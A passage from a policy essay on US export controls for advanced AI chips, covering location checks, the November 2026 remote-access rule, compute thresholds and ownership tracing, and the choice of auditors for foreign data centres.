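When a chip stops answering, the reason is therefore unclear, but the pattern across many chips can still be informative. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year, or nine a week. The rate is rough because it comes from only about five replacements a year. But if 2,000 chips stopped answering in one week and never came back, ordinary faults would be very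 unlikely to be the cause.

Like a site visit, a correct reply reveals nothing about who is renting the chip or which lender has a claim on it.

### Fewer visits, better chosen

At a running data centre, location checks could replace much of the routine work of counting chips. A daily check would cover every connected chip and show within a day or so if one had stopped responding, rather than months later at the next annual visit. If a few dishonest companies in Malaysia sold all their chips, their data centres would stop responding and officials would know where to send inspectors.

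A timed reply can also catch some deceptions that an inspector might miss. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men connected with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and leaving non-working replicas for inspectors to find. A replica without a working chip would fail the timed check because it has no key to sign a reply.

Officials would still need to visit when chips arrive, since a landmark can't check them until they are running. They would also need to follow up when chips stop responding without explanation, first by live video if the site is far away and then in person. For boxed chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper test in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Embassy staff would check the chips and return them. Embassies would need secure storage and trained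 people, so the paper recommends starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

Location evidence would improve a certificate most by accounting for chips between the half-yearly inventories, where the old guidelines were weakest. If BIS or an independent body ran the landmarks, officials could notice the loss of 2,000 chips within days, without relying on the operator's figures. They could also release each new delivery only after nearly all the chips from the previous one had responded from the approved area, with an explanation for the rest. If a buyer diverted the first 2,000 chips, the next shipment would then stay with the supplier.

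## Can a data centre show who uses its chips?

A data centre in Osaka could pass every location check while a company in Shanghai rented all the centre's chips over a network. If the Shanghai company tried to buy the same chips for its own data centre in Osaka, the exporter would need a licence.

Until November 2026, US export law mostly ignored the rental of computing power over a network, because BIS did not regard it as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS took a similar view of software. Foreigners could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. This approach is sensible for office software but suits AI training badly, because the customer leaves with a trained model.

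### What needs a licence

The rule of 19 November 2026 regulates the supply of chips to data centres but does not define renting out their computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will give certain customers a "significant volume of computing power". These customers are companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The requirement applies to data centres in friendly countries such as Japan and Norway as well as in risky ones.

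Under the export regulations, a company has "knowledge" if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking a data centre about its customers.

Splitting the chips between buildings does not always avoid a compute threshold either, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the sites could be in different cities.

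A data centre can also come under the rule long after it receives its chips. Suppose it buys them for Japanese customers and two years later starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Under the export regulations, changing how an item is used within a foreign country can count as a transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator would need a licence first, even if it had no part in the original export. It could not rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content, because a controlled US-origin chip stays controlled inside a foreign-made server.

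Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after it took effect, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS probably threatens their future supply of chips because an operator that carries on with an old contract may not be exporting or transferring anything. The threat is much weaker for a company that has all the chips it needs than for a growing cloud company. Some shipments that were already on their way have a 30-day allowance.

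BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it normally applies when a Chinese company wants to own advanced chips abroad. One reason to be more lenient about renting is that an operator can end a customer's access in minutes, while a chip that has left the building is hard to recover. But ending access does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

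The exemption for commercial recommender systems lets a Chinese online shop rent any number of chips for its product recommendations. It is also the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer is computing.

### Five countries and the chip factories

The same rule requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

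Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has published reporting instructions, which it warns may change. The exemption does not cover remote access. An American cloud company in Malaysia could receive 10,000 chips without a licence, but it would need one if the seller knew that the data centre would rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer.

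The rule's other main change concerns chip factories. The earlier due diligence rule requires a factory that makes an advanced chip to presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip unless there is acceptable evidence that it isn't. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in certain countries. Without this change, a company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia's chips might have had a factory abroad make chips of its own design.

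### A threshold joined to an identity

Whether the remote access control applies depends on how much computing power is rented and who the customer is. If a data centre rents 100,000 H100s to a Japanese carmaker, none of that computing power counts towards the threshold. The same data centre needs a licence to rent 800 to a Chinese carmaker for training a driving system. This avoids the main fault of the national caps, under which each purchase reduced the allowance left for other customers, regardless of who the buyer was.

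The control does not certify any facility. It sets no standard for guards, alarms or network security, and BIS publishes no list of approved data centres. A data centre with no Chinese customers meets the remote access rule even if it is badly protected, and one that exceeds the threshold needs a licence even if it satisfies every control in FedRAMP High. Microsoft had asked for certified data centres partly to keep adversaries away from advanced AI services. BIS has adopted that aim without certification, which makes the rule quicker to introduce but leaves honest operators with no approval to show suppliers.

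Each company in the supply chain has to satisfy itself about who will use the chips. The chip seller asks the server maker, the server maker asks the data centre, and the data centre asks its customers. If one company gets a wrong answer, those further up the chain may rely on it. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, exporters may also have to give BIS a list of remote users before the chips ship.

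### Tracing owners and counting chips

An operator first has to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Comparing the customer's name with US government lists is not enough, because most Chinese companies are on no list and a subsidiary may have an unrelated name. Exporters faced a similar problem under BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS told exporters to check ownership separately, since its combined screening list was no longer exhaustive. BIS later suspended that rule, and a notice summarised beneath PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Data centres still have to check ownership during the suspension, because the remote access rule has its own ownership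 test.

A customer registered in Singapore might be wholly owned by a Cayman Islands holding company that is itself 80 per cent owned by a company in Shenzhen. The operator would have to trace ownership through three countries to learn that the customer has a Chinese ultimate parent and so needs a licence. If the Shenzhen company owned only 20 per cent, the customer would probably have a different ultimate parent. The operator would still need to know about the stake, because BIS expects checks on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. The duty to investigate is therefore wider than the test for a licence, and operators will find many customers with some Chinese ownership that need no licence.

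Counting the chips is easier, because a cloud company already records which machines each customer reserves and for how long, for billing. Under the export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, licence applicants had to calculate total TPP by adding up the figure for each chip, and an operator can do the same. It needs to distinguish chip models, since about 200 GB300s reach the same threshold as 758 H100s.

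TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how heavily a customer uses them, so a customer's total depends on how many chips it can access at the time of measurement. A Chinese customer that reserves 1,500 H100s for twelve hours a day has access to 23.7 million TPP during those hours and none for the rest of the day. Its average is 11.9 million, just below the 12 million threshold. Using the peak is more cautious, because Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying whenever access exceeds that threshold.

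An operator also has to check its smaller customers. If BIS counts all restricted customers together, 76 Chinese start-ups with ten H100s each would take a data centre over the threshold, although each would spend only about $175,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. Once an operator has identified these customers, it can put them in one group and set a limit for the group, such as 11 million TPP, in the software that assigns chips. The software then delays any request that would take the group over the limit.

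The operator should keep the ownership documents, the reservation logs and a record of each decision about a customer. Export regulations generally require companies to keep records for five years. These records are also the operator's best defence if a customer turns out to have lied.

### A worked example

Suppose a Japanese cloud company has linked data centres in Osaka and Fukuoka and rents H100s to three customers. One is a Tokyo game studio whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. Another is a Japanese bank. The third is an online shop in Hangzhou, which trains a chatbot in Osaka and runs product recommendations in Fukuoka.

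| Customer and use | H100s in Osaka | H100s in Fukuoka | Computing power that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game studio | 400 | 200 | 9.50 million TPP |
| Bank | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| Online shop, chatbot | 100 | 0 | 1.58 million TPP |
| Online shop, recommendations | 0 | 150 | None, if exempt |
| Total | 1,500 | 350 | 11.08 million TPP |

The company is about 0.92 million TPP below the threshold. If it had taken the game studio's Tokyo address at face value, it would have counted only the chatbot and thought it had room for another 657 H100s.

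Now the shop decides that its chatbot matters more than its recommendations, and moves 58 chips from recommendations to the chatbot. It signs no new contract and rents no more chips, but the total rises to 12,000,656 TPP, so the Japanese company needs a licence. The company can't know this unless it knows what the shop is doing with the chips in Fukuoka.

Crossing the 12 million TPP threshold would also affect the bank. The licence requirement applies to chips going to a data centre that serves restricted customers above that level, so a later order of 500 H100s for the bank's work would probably need a licence. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep restricted customers in separate facilities, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider doing so.

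If the two sites were not linked, Osaka would have 7.92 million TPP that counts toward the threshold and Fukuoka 3.17 million, both well below it. The same customers could then grow to nearly 24 million TPP across both sites. A company that rented 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would have 7,500. It would struggle to train a single large model on them, but it could run many copies of an existing one. BIS gave both training and running models as reasons for the rule, so the treatment of linked sites fits only the training aim well.

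It is not even clear whether the company should add the studio and the shop together. BIS's background to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" from a restricted country, and Wiley also uses the singular, but Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If each customer has its own threshold, the Japanese company could rent 750 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers without a licence. Adding customers together is safer and fits the word "aggregate" better, although "aggregate" could just mean adding up chips. BIS could settle the question in one sentence and should do so before the February deadline.

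### What operators can learn without reading the data

Customers often insist that their cloud provider not look at their data, and some chips, including the H100, can encrypt data during processing so that the provider can't. Most of the rule doesn't require the operator to see this data. The operator's reservation system shows how many chips a customer has, and company records show who owns the customer. Only the recommender exemption requires knowing what the customer is computing.

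*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argued that cloud providers could use billing and technical data, much of which they already collect, to estimate how much computation a customer performs and to help tell training from other uses. Heim and colleagues also saw a role for providers as record keepers and verifiers.

Training a model and serving it to the public produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, which a data centre operator can see without opening a customer's files. In a large training run, hundreds or thousands of chips usually work in step for days or weeks, constantly exchanging data with each other but little with the outside world. Serving a model involves many short requests, which rise and fall with the time of day.

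Telling different AI jobs apart requires more detailed measurements. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers labelled records of processor and memory activity from a university computing cluster to develop ways of doing this. The aim was to use the machines more efficiently, and the people running the jobs had no reason to disguise them. A customer that wanted to hide a forbidden training run could spread it over more time, add meaningless work or imitate the traffic of a permitted service. These methods would slow the run and make it more expensive, but nobody has shown how well classification would work against them in a commercial data centre.

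The recommender exemption is a particularly hard case because modern recommender systems increasingly resemble language models. An operator might be able to tell a huge training run from a service that responds to shoppers' clicks, but it would have much more trouble telling whether a model predicts the next purchase or the next word. A reasonable minimum for a large exempt customer would be a description of the system, a contractual promise and occasional questions when the pattern of use changes, though the operator would still be relying partly on the customer's word.

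### Was the earlier renting lawful?

Many Chinese companies had rented advanced chips abroad for years before the rule. Wiley's lawyers say US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. Morrison Foerster objects that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of such arrangements. The disagreement matters to companies that signed contracts relying on the earlier opinions, because violating export law can bring heavy fines and, if wilful, prison.

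Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to most of the world "for" a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Much of the argument is likely to be about what "for" means. On a narrow reading, chips are "for" the company that receives them. The example in BIS's 2024 text of the regulation, a Chinese cloud provider located in another country, supports this reading. On a broad reading, chips that a Malaysian company buys to serve one Chinese customer are also "for" that customer.

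The narrow reading is more convincing for ordinary cloud services. BIS had twice told the industry that supplying computing capacity was outside the rules, and companies had little reason to think that a single preposition had reversed this. The broad reading is stronger when a Chinese customer chooses the chips, pays for them before the operator orders them and has exclusive use of them for most of their working lives, because that is close to buying them. The reported advance payments by Alibaba's subsidiary to Megaspeed and others show that large sums can depend on which reading applies, although paying in advance does not by itself make a rental a purchase.

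Guidance issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2026 did not remove the doubt. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items to country group* (2026), companies had asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS said it did. BIS also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that they did not have to stop ongoing use, as long as their activities otherwise complied with the regulations. This helps a company only if it already knows that its activities complied, which is the point in dispute.

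Supporters of the November rule have not helped BIS's case. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the end of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". A loophole is normally a way to do something without breaking the law. BIS would do better to focus on future conduct and pursue past rentals only where there is evidence of deception, or of a use the rules already forbade, such as military intelligence.

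Companies may also object to how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without notice or comment, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures and from most of the court review that applies to other federal rules, so a complaint about procedure alone is unlikely to succeed. A company would have a better chance if it argued that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

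Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule it now has to interpret. BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has long traced hidden owners in its sanctions work, which may explain the rule's emphasis on ownership. But data centres will take their questions about linked sites and peak use to BIS, whose officials may have to ask another department what the wording was meant to cover.

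### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer power over remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The 2018 act authorises controls on exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The Remote Access Security Act would amend it to cover remote access as well. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

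BIS issued the November rule under its existing powers, so the rule does not depend on the bill. The bill could still make a practical difference within the United States. The new licence requirement applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Sending a chip from a factory to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. As written, the rule therefore seems to let an American cloud company rent 10,000 chips in Virginia to a Chinese customer that could not rent 1,000 in Osaka without a licence, provided that no other control applies. American officials can inspect the Virginia data centre and demand its records under American law, but the customer gets the same trained model from either place.

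The bill would let BIS close that gap by regulating the service. It would also strengthen the government's position on existing contracts, since BIS could require a licence for continued access without showing that anyone had transferred a chip. But a power over remote access could reach well beyond large AI clusters to everyday cloud services with millions of foreign users. A threshold like the one in the November rule would therefore be even more important under the bill, to keep small customers out of the licensing system.

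### Resellers and hidden owners

Many data centres lease a block of chips to a reseller, which rents out parts of it to its own customers. BIS covers "indirect" access, so the owner of the chips is responsible for computing power that reaches a Chinese company through a reseller. But the owner's records show one tenant with, say, 2,000 chips, and only the reseller knows who its customers are. The owner can require a customer list in the contract, but if there are several resellers in a row, each list is only as reliable as the one before it.

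It is also unclear how far "indirect" extends. A Singapore software company might rent 1,000 H100s to run an AI service and sell most of its output to businesses in China. Those customers never reserve a chip, and they may not know where the service runs. If they can only ask the service questions, they have much less control over the computing power than a customer that trains its own model. But if the company trains models to order for them, the arrangement differs little from renting them the chips. BIS needs a test for such cases, perhaps based on who chooses the work and who keeps the resulting model.

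Hidden ownership is harder still to detect, because the documents may be false or may trace ownership only as far as a country that keeps owners' names secret. Someone can hold shares on another person's behalf, and a company can move its headquarters while its staff and investors stay where they were. Network addresses are poor evidence, since customers can easily connect through another country. Payments are more useful. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the threshold spends about $13 million a year, and an operator can reasonably ask a new company with no visible business where that money comes from. If the answer is poor, the operator can refuse the customer without having to prove anything.

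An operator that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies does not break the rule, because a violation requires knowledge that the operator lacks. This is fair to the operator, but a forbidden customer can still use the chips. Officials would then have to pursue the customer, which may be a shell company with no assets and no staff outside China.

The exemption for American companies in the five newly restricted countries depends on the same information. The exemption gives anyone who wants chips in Malaysia without a licence a reason to have a US headquarters, so exporters need to know whether an unfamiliar American parent is genuine. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to a federal register, so exporters will have to rely largely on what the company chooses to show them.

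## Who would audit the data centres?

BIS can put little trust in a data centre's customer list, ownership papers and chip inventory unless someone other than the operator checks them. Auditors must be able to enter the building, understand the equipment and penalise the operator for problems, and they must have no reason to overlook any. Five kinds of auditor could do the work, but each falls short on at least one of these requirements.

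| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officers | Need consent or the host government's help | Strong on export law, weaker on data centres | No stake in the buyer, but open to political pressure | Can stop exports; fines are hard to collect abroad |
| Host governments | Can enter under their own law | Varies widely | Often want the investment | Fines, prison and closure, for breaches of local law |
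| Accredited private assessors | By contract | Strong on cybersecurity | The company they assess usually pays them | Can only refuse a certificate |
| Chip makers | By contract | Know the chips best | Earn money from the buyer | Can stop their own sales |
| An international body | By treaty or as a condition of sale | Would have to hire from scratch | Depends on its members | Can report a breach to governments |

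### BIS officers

BIS's export control officers, who are posted to American embassies and consulates, do most of its end-use checks. BIS had 11 of them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and 12 by June 2025, according to Axios (2025). In July 2026, Kessler asked Congress to fund an increase in enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the additional 40 would be export control officers.

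The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 135 each, nearly three a week. At that pace an officer can look at a machine tool or interview a distributor, but checking 300 chips would take two people about three days.

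Nobody publishes a count of the data centres outside the United States that hold large numbers of advanced chips. The research firm Synergy counted 1,136 very large data centres worldwide at the end of 2024, with 54 per cent of their capacity in the United States. If the number of sites in each country is roughly proportional to capacity, about 520 are outside the United States. Some of those are in China and many have few AI chips, but the count leaves out newer companies such as Megaspeed, so 500 is a reasonable figure for planning.

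If BIS inspected each of the 500 data centres twice a year, and each inspection took two officers one week, including travel and paperwork, the inspections would require about 45 full-time officers. BIS could not do this with 25 officers, and if it had 65, only about 20 would be left to check every other kind of controlled export in the rest of the world.

BIS's funding is growing from a low base. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts its enforcement funding at $87 million for fiscal year 2025. That rose to $122 million in 2026, and Kessler requested $301 million for 2027. Mondaq gives the request for the whole bureau as $450 million, up from $235 million. Earlier growth was slower. GAO found that funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS also cannot count on receiving what Congress approves. In March 2025 the White House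 budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5 per cent of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

More officers won't help much if nobody follows up on their work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for checks over five years and left 99 of those checks open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, and in 13 cases staff had failed to add companies with bad results to an internal watch list. Senior officials learned of the backlog from the auditors. The 23 missed checks covered about $1.75 million of goods, so the direct harm was probably small, but BIS would use the same system for AI chips.

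The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found similar problems in checks meant to keep goods from reaching Russia and Belarus. In 111 of the 157 cases that auditors reviewed, staff had left shipping records or the inspectors' evidence out of the system. Specialists also used different methods to choose which shipments to check, with one looking back 12 months and another five years. BIS answered that the checks caught problems, since almost 20 per cent had led to unfavourable findings about the buyer. That is a fair defence of the checks BIS did, but it doesn't address the missing records.

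The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many checks would be enough. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to hurry. Its worry about quotas is reasonable, but officials can calculate how many chips to sample at a site without telling anyone to rush. They would also find it hard to defend a budget request without such a figure.

BIS inspects sites abroad more often than its lack of legal power there suggests. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of restricting companies when a requested check did not take place in time. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, testified that the bureau put 31 companies in China on its Unverified List in 2023 for this reason. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions must explain part of the increase, but the threat of being restricted probably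 helped.

BIS officers earn nothing from a sale, but they don't do every end-use check. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that some checks were done by Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote American exports. Such an official might introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. BIS should not use these staff to inspect AI data centres, where a bad report could cost an American company billions of dollars.

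BIS can impose only modest fines. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and Peters told Congress that this was too little. A smuggler who makes a 30 per cent profit on each shipment would lose money on average only if the chance of paying the full fine was above 15 per cent. Prison is a greater threat than fines to people whom American prosecutors can reach. For a Malaysian company with no American assets, the main threat is losing its supply of chips.

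### The older VEU programme in China

BIS has had most of these problems before with certified sites. It created the VEU programme in 2007 for companies in China. One of the first five was the Chinese chip maker SMIC, which the United States put on its Entity List in 2020. According to the Federal Register rule of October 2024, these companies could transfer goods within the country more freely than data centres.

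The Government Accountability Office reviewed the programme in 2008. BIS had made on-site reviews a condition of approval, but the Chinese government had not agreed to them, and the existing arrangement for end-use visits did not cover them. The office recommended suspending the programme in China until BIS had secured access. The two governments reached an understanding early in 2009, more than a year after the first approvals. A new scheme would repeat the mistake if BIS certified a data centre before its host government had agreed to inspections.

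Another weakness of the programme is that a company can lose its status without being accused of misuse. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to receive American chip-making equipment at their factories in China. In late August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw their status at the end of the year, though it did not accuse either company of misusing the equipment. In its annual report, BIS described the change as closing a "Biden-era loophole" and said that it now controlled the factories' capacity and level of technology. It later gave both companies annual approvals for 2026.

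BIS had a good reason to want that control, but a company that can lose its status despite keeping every promise has less reason to spend heavily on compliance. A certificate for data centres should therefore distinguish between breaches and changes of policy. BIS could suspend shipments at once for a breach, but give compliant companies a fixed period of notice when policy changes.

### Malaysia and the powers of host governments

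Malaysian officials can legally enter a data centre in Johor without the owner's permission, but they may look only for activity that Malaysia has made illegal. In 2025, after pressure from the US government, Malaysia introduced controls on moving American AI chips, but it has no comparable law on how data centres use them.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government was considering a law to monitor data centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in.

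A register like this would give inspectors a starting figure that operators had a legal duty to get right. But the plan as Johari described it has two large gaps. It concerns people who want to build data centres, so the 55 already operating might not have to disclose anything. The list of disclosures also doesn't include customers.

The second gap reflects a difference between the two governments. Johari wanted to be sure that companies imported restricted chips for use in Malaysia, not for re-export. He had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, saying that if it bought GPUs for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". On this view, a data centre in Johor that rents every chip to a Chinese company breaks no Malaysian law, although the same arrangement may need a licence under US rules.

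Malaysia has reason to be careful about closing that gap. China is its largest trading partner, and Malaysia would be using its own inspectors to enforce a foreign government's rules against Chinese customers. It had no vote on those rules, and Washington has changed them several times in four years. Passing its register to BIS would also give the US government the commercial secrets of local operators that compete with American cloud companies, but if Malaysia passed on only a summary, BIS would have to trust that it was accurate.

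A workable division would have Malaysia count chips and record customers under its own law, with American officers joining some visits. BIS would then decide for itself who could buy more chips. Neither government would have to enforce the other's law. Washington would also have to share what it knows, which it was slow to do when Singapore's police asked for help with Megaspeed. BIS has some basis for such arrangements, since its annual report mentions trade agreements that require several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement.

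Host governments also want data centres, which bring construction, tax revenue and prestige. An official who finds a serious problem may drive away the next investor. Their inspections can still be useful, but this conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to recheck a few of the sites they pass.

### Accredited private assessors

Private firms could supply the auditors that BIS is short of. The American government already relies on such firms to check cloud companies and defence contractors, through two separate systems.

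Under FedRAMP, the cloud company hires and pays an assessment firm. An accreditation organisation called A2LA first examines the firm against an international standard for inspection bodies. The firm then tests the cloud company's security controls and writes a report, and a government agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department began phasing into its contracts in November 2025, follows a similar pattern. A private organisation, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessment firms, and contractors choose and pay them. The rules restrict assessors from judging companies they have recently advised. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information need a private assessor every three years, and government assessors handle the highest level.

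Reviews of both FedRAMP and CMMC have found weak supervision. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete security documents, including reports of test results, at agencies that used FedRAMP. In January 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that officials had not done enough to ensure that firms authorised for CMMC work met all the requirements. Assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025 American prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding a cloud platform's security gaps from outside assessors.

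A more basic problem is that an assessor who fails a client may lose that client. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists examined this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of nearly 500 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited also polluted less.

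BIS could copy this almost exactly. Every certified data centre would pay a fee based only on its size, BIS would assign the assessor at random, and its own officers would recheck perhaps one site in twenty. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS to charge for applications, so Congress might have to approve the fee.

Assessors would also need new skills. A FedRAMP firm knows how to test passwords, encryption and access logs. Matching chips to a supplier's list is closer to stock auditing, and tracing a customer's owners through companies in the Cayman Islands is closer to accounting or bank compliance. Certifying a data centre might therefore take two firms, or one firm with all of these skills, and few such firms exist yet.

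### Megaspeed's chip census

Megaspeed has offered a form of private audit. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has retained an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its export compliance. A full count would be useful because officials have not published one. American lawyers would also risk their careers, and possibly prison, if they knowingly gave BIS false figures.

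The arrangement is still a weak test of independence. Megaspeed chose the firm, and presumably pays it and sets its task. The firm also owes its loyalty to Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation. Legal privilege may let Megaspeed withhold an unwelcome result.

In 2021 MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its own cybersecurity. The next year a consultant it had hired put the true score at minus 142. The consultant seems to have done an honest job, but the result went only to MORSECORP. The company did not correct the official figure until June 2023, three months after a government subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

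The list an auditor starts from matters as much as the choice of firm. On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors brought new charges in the Supermicro smuggling case. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports their allegation that a Supermicro co-founder told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. The co-founder pleaded not guilty to the original charges in April. If the allegation is true, auditors who start from Megaspeed's own purchase records could find every chip listed and still miss those servers.

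A convincing census would start from the suppliers' serial numbers and let BIS choose chips to recheck, and the law firm would have to send BIS the results whatever they were. BIS set up a similar arrangement in 2018, when it lifted an export ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. One of the conditions was that ZTE pay for a compliance team for ten years. BIS selected the team, which had to answer to BIS.

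### Chip makers as inspectors

Nvidia knows its chips better than any government does, and customers who want more of them have a strong reason to let its staff inspect their data centres. When Megaspeed resisted inspections, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped sales to the company and told the chief executive, Jensen Huang, only afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). It is encouraging that a lawyer could cut off such a large customer without first asking Huang.

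Huang could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the resistance. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, Teter told lawmakers that American authorities had sought records on the company late in 2024, months before BIS's much broader request of May 2025. A rule requiring chip makers to report any refused inspection within a few days would cost them almost nothing, and BIS would learn of refusals without having to know what to ask for.

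A supplier may have divided loyalties or, worse, executives who help smugglers. The co-founder charged in the Supermicro case was also an executive vice president and board member, according to BIS's annual report. If prosecutors are right, he was helping the smugglers, and an audit he could influence would have protected them.

Someone therefore has to check the chip makers too. A December 2024 Senate report recommended that outsiders periodically review advanced chip companies' export control plans (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia expanded its export control and national security programmes on 30 November 2026, the week Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026). The timing suggests that companies do more when they expect to be questioned.

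### An international inspectorate

Some people want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement. It would require countries to keep clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in facilities that inspectors could monitor. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither carries out inspections.

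Nuclear inspection is a good model for counting chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations and carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year, comparing what it finds with each country's records. Chips should be easier to account for than uranium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, always with some error. Each chip is individually identifiable, and few companies make them. Exporting countries also make IAEA inspection a condition of many nuclear sales. The United States could attach a similar condition to chip sales without waiting for a world treaty or for China to join.

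The analogy with nuclear inspections works poorly for monitoring how chips are used. Uranium has to go through slow industrial steps before anyone can make a weapon from it, whereas a data centre operator can switch thousands of chips from a bank's work to a forbidden customer's in minutes. To detect the switch, inspectors would need ongoing access to records that operators and their customers consider confidential.

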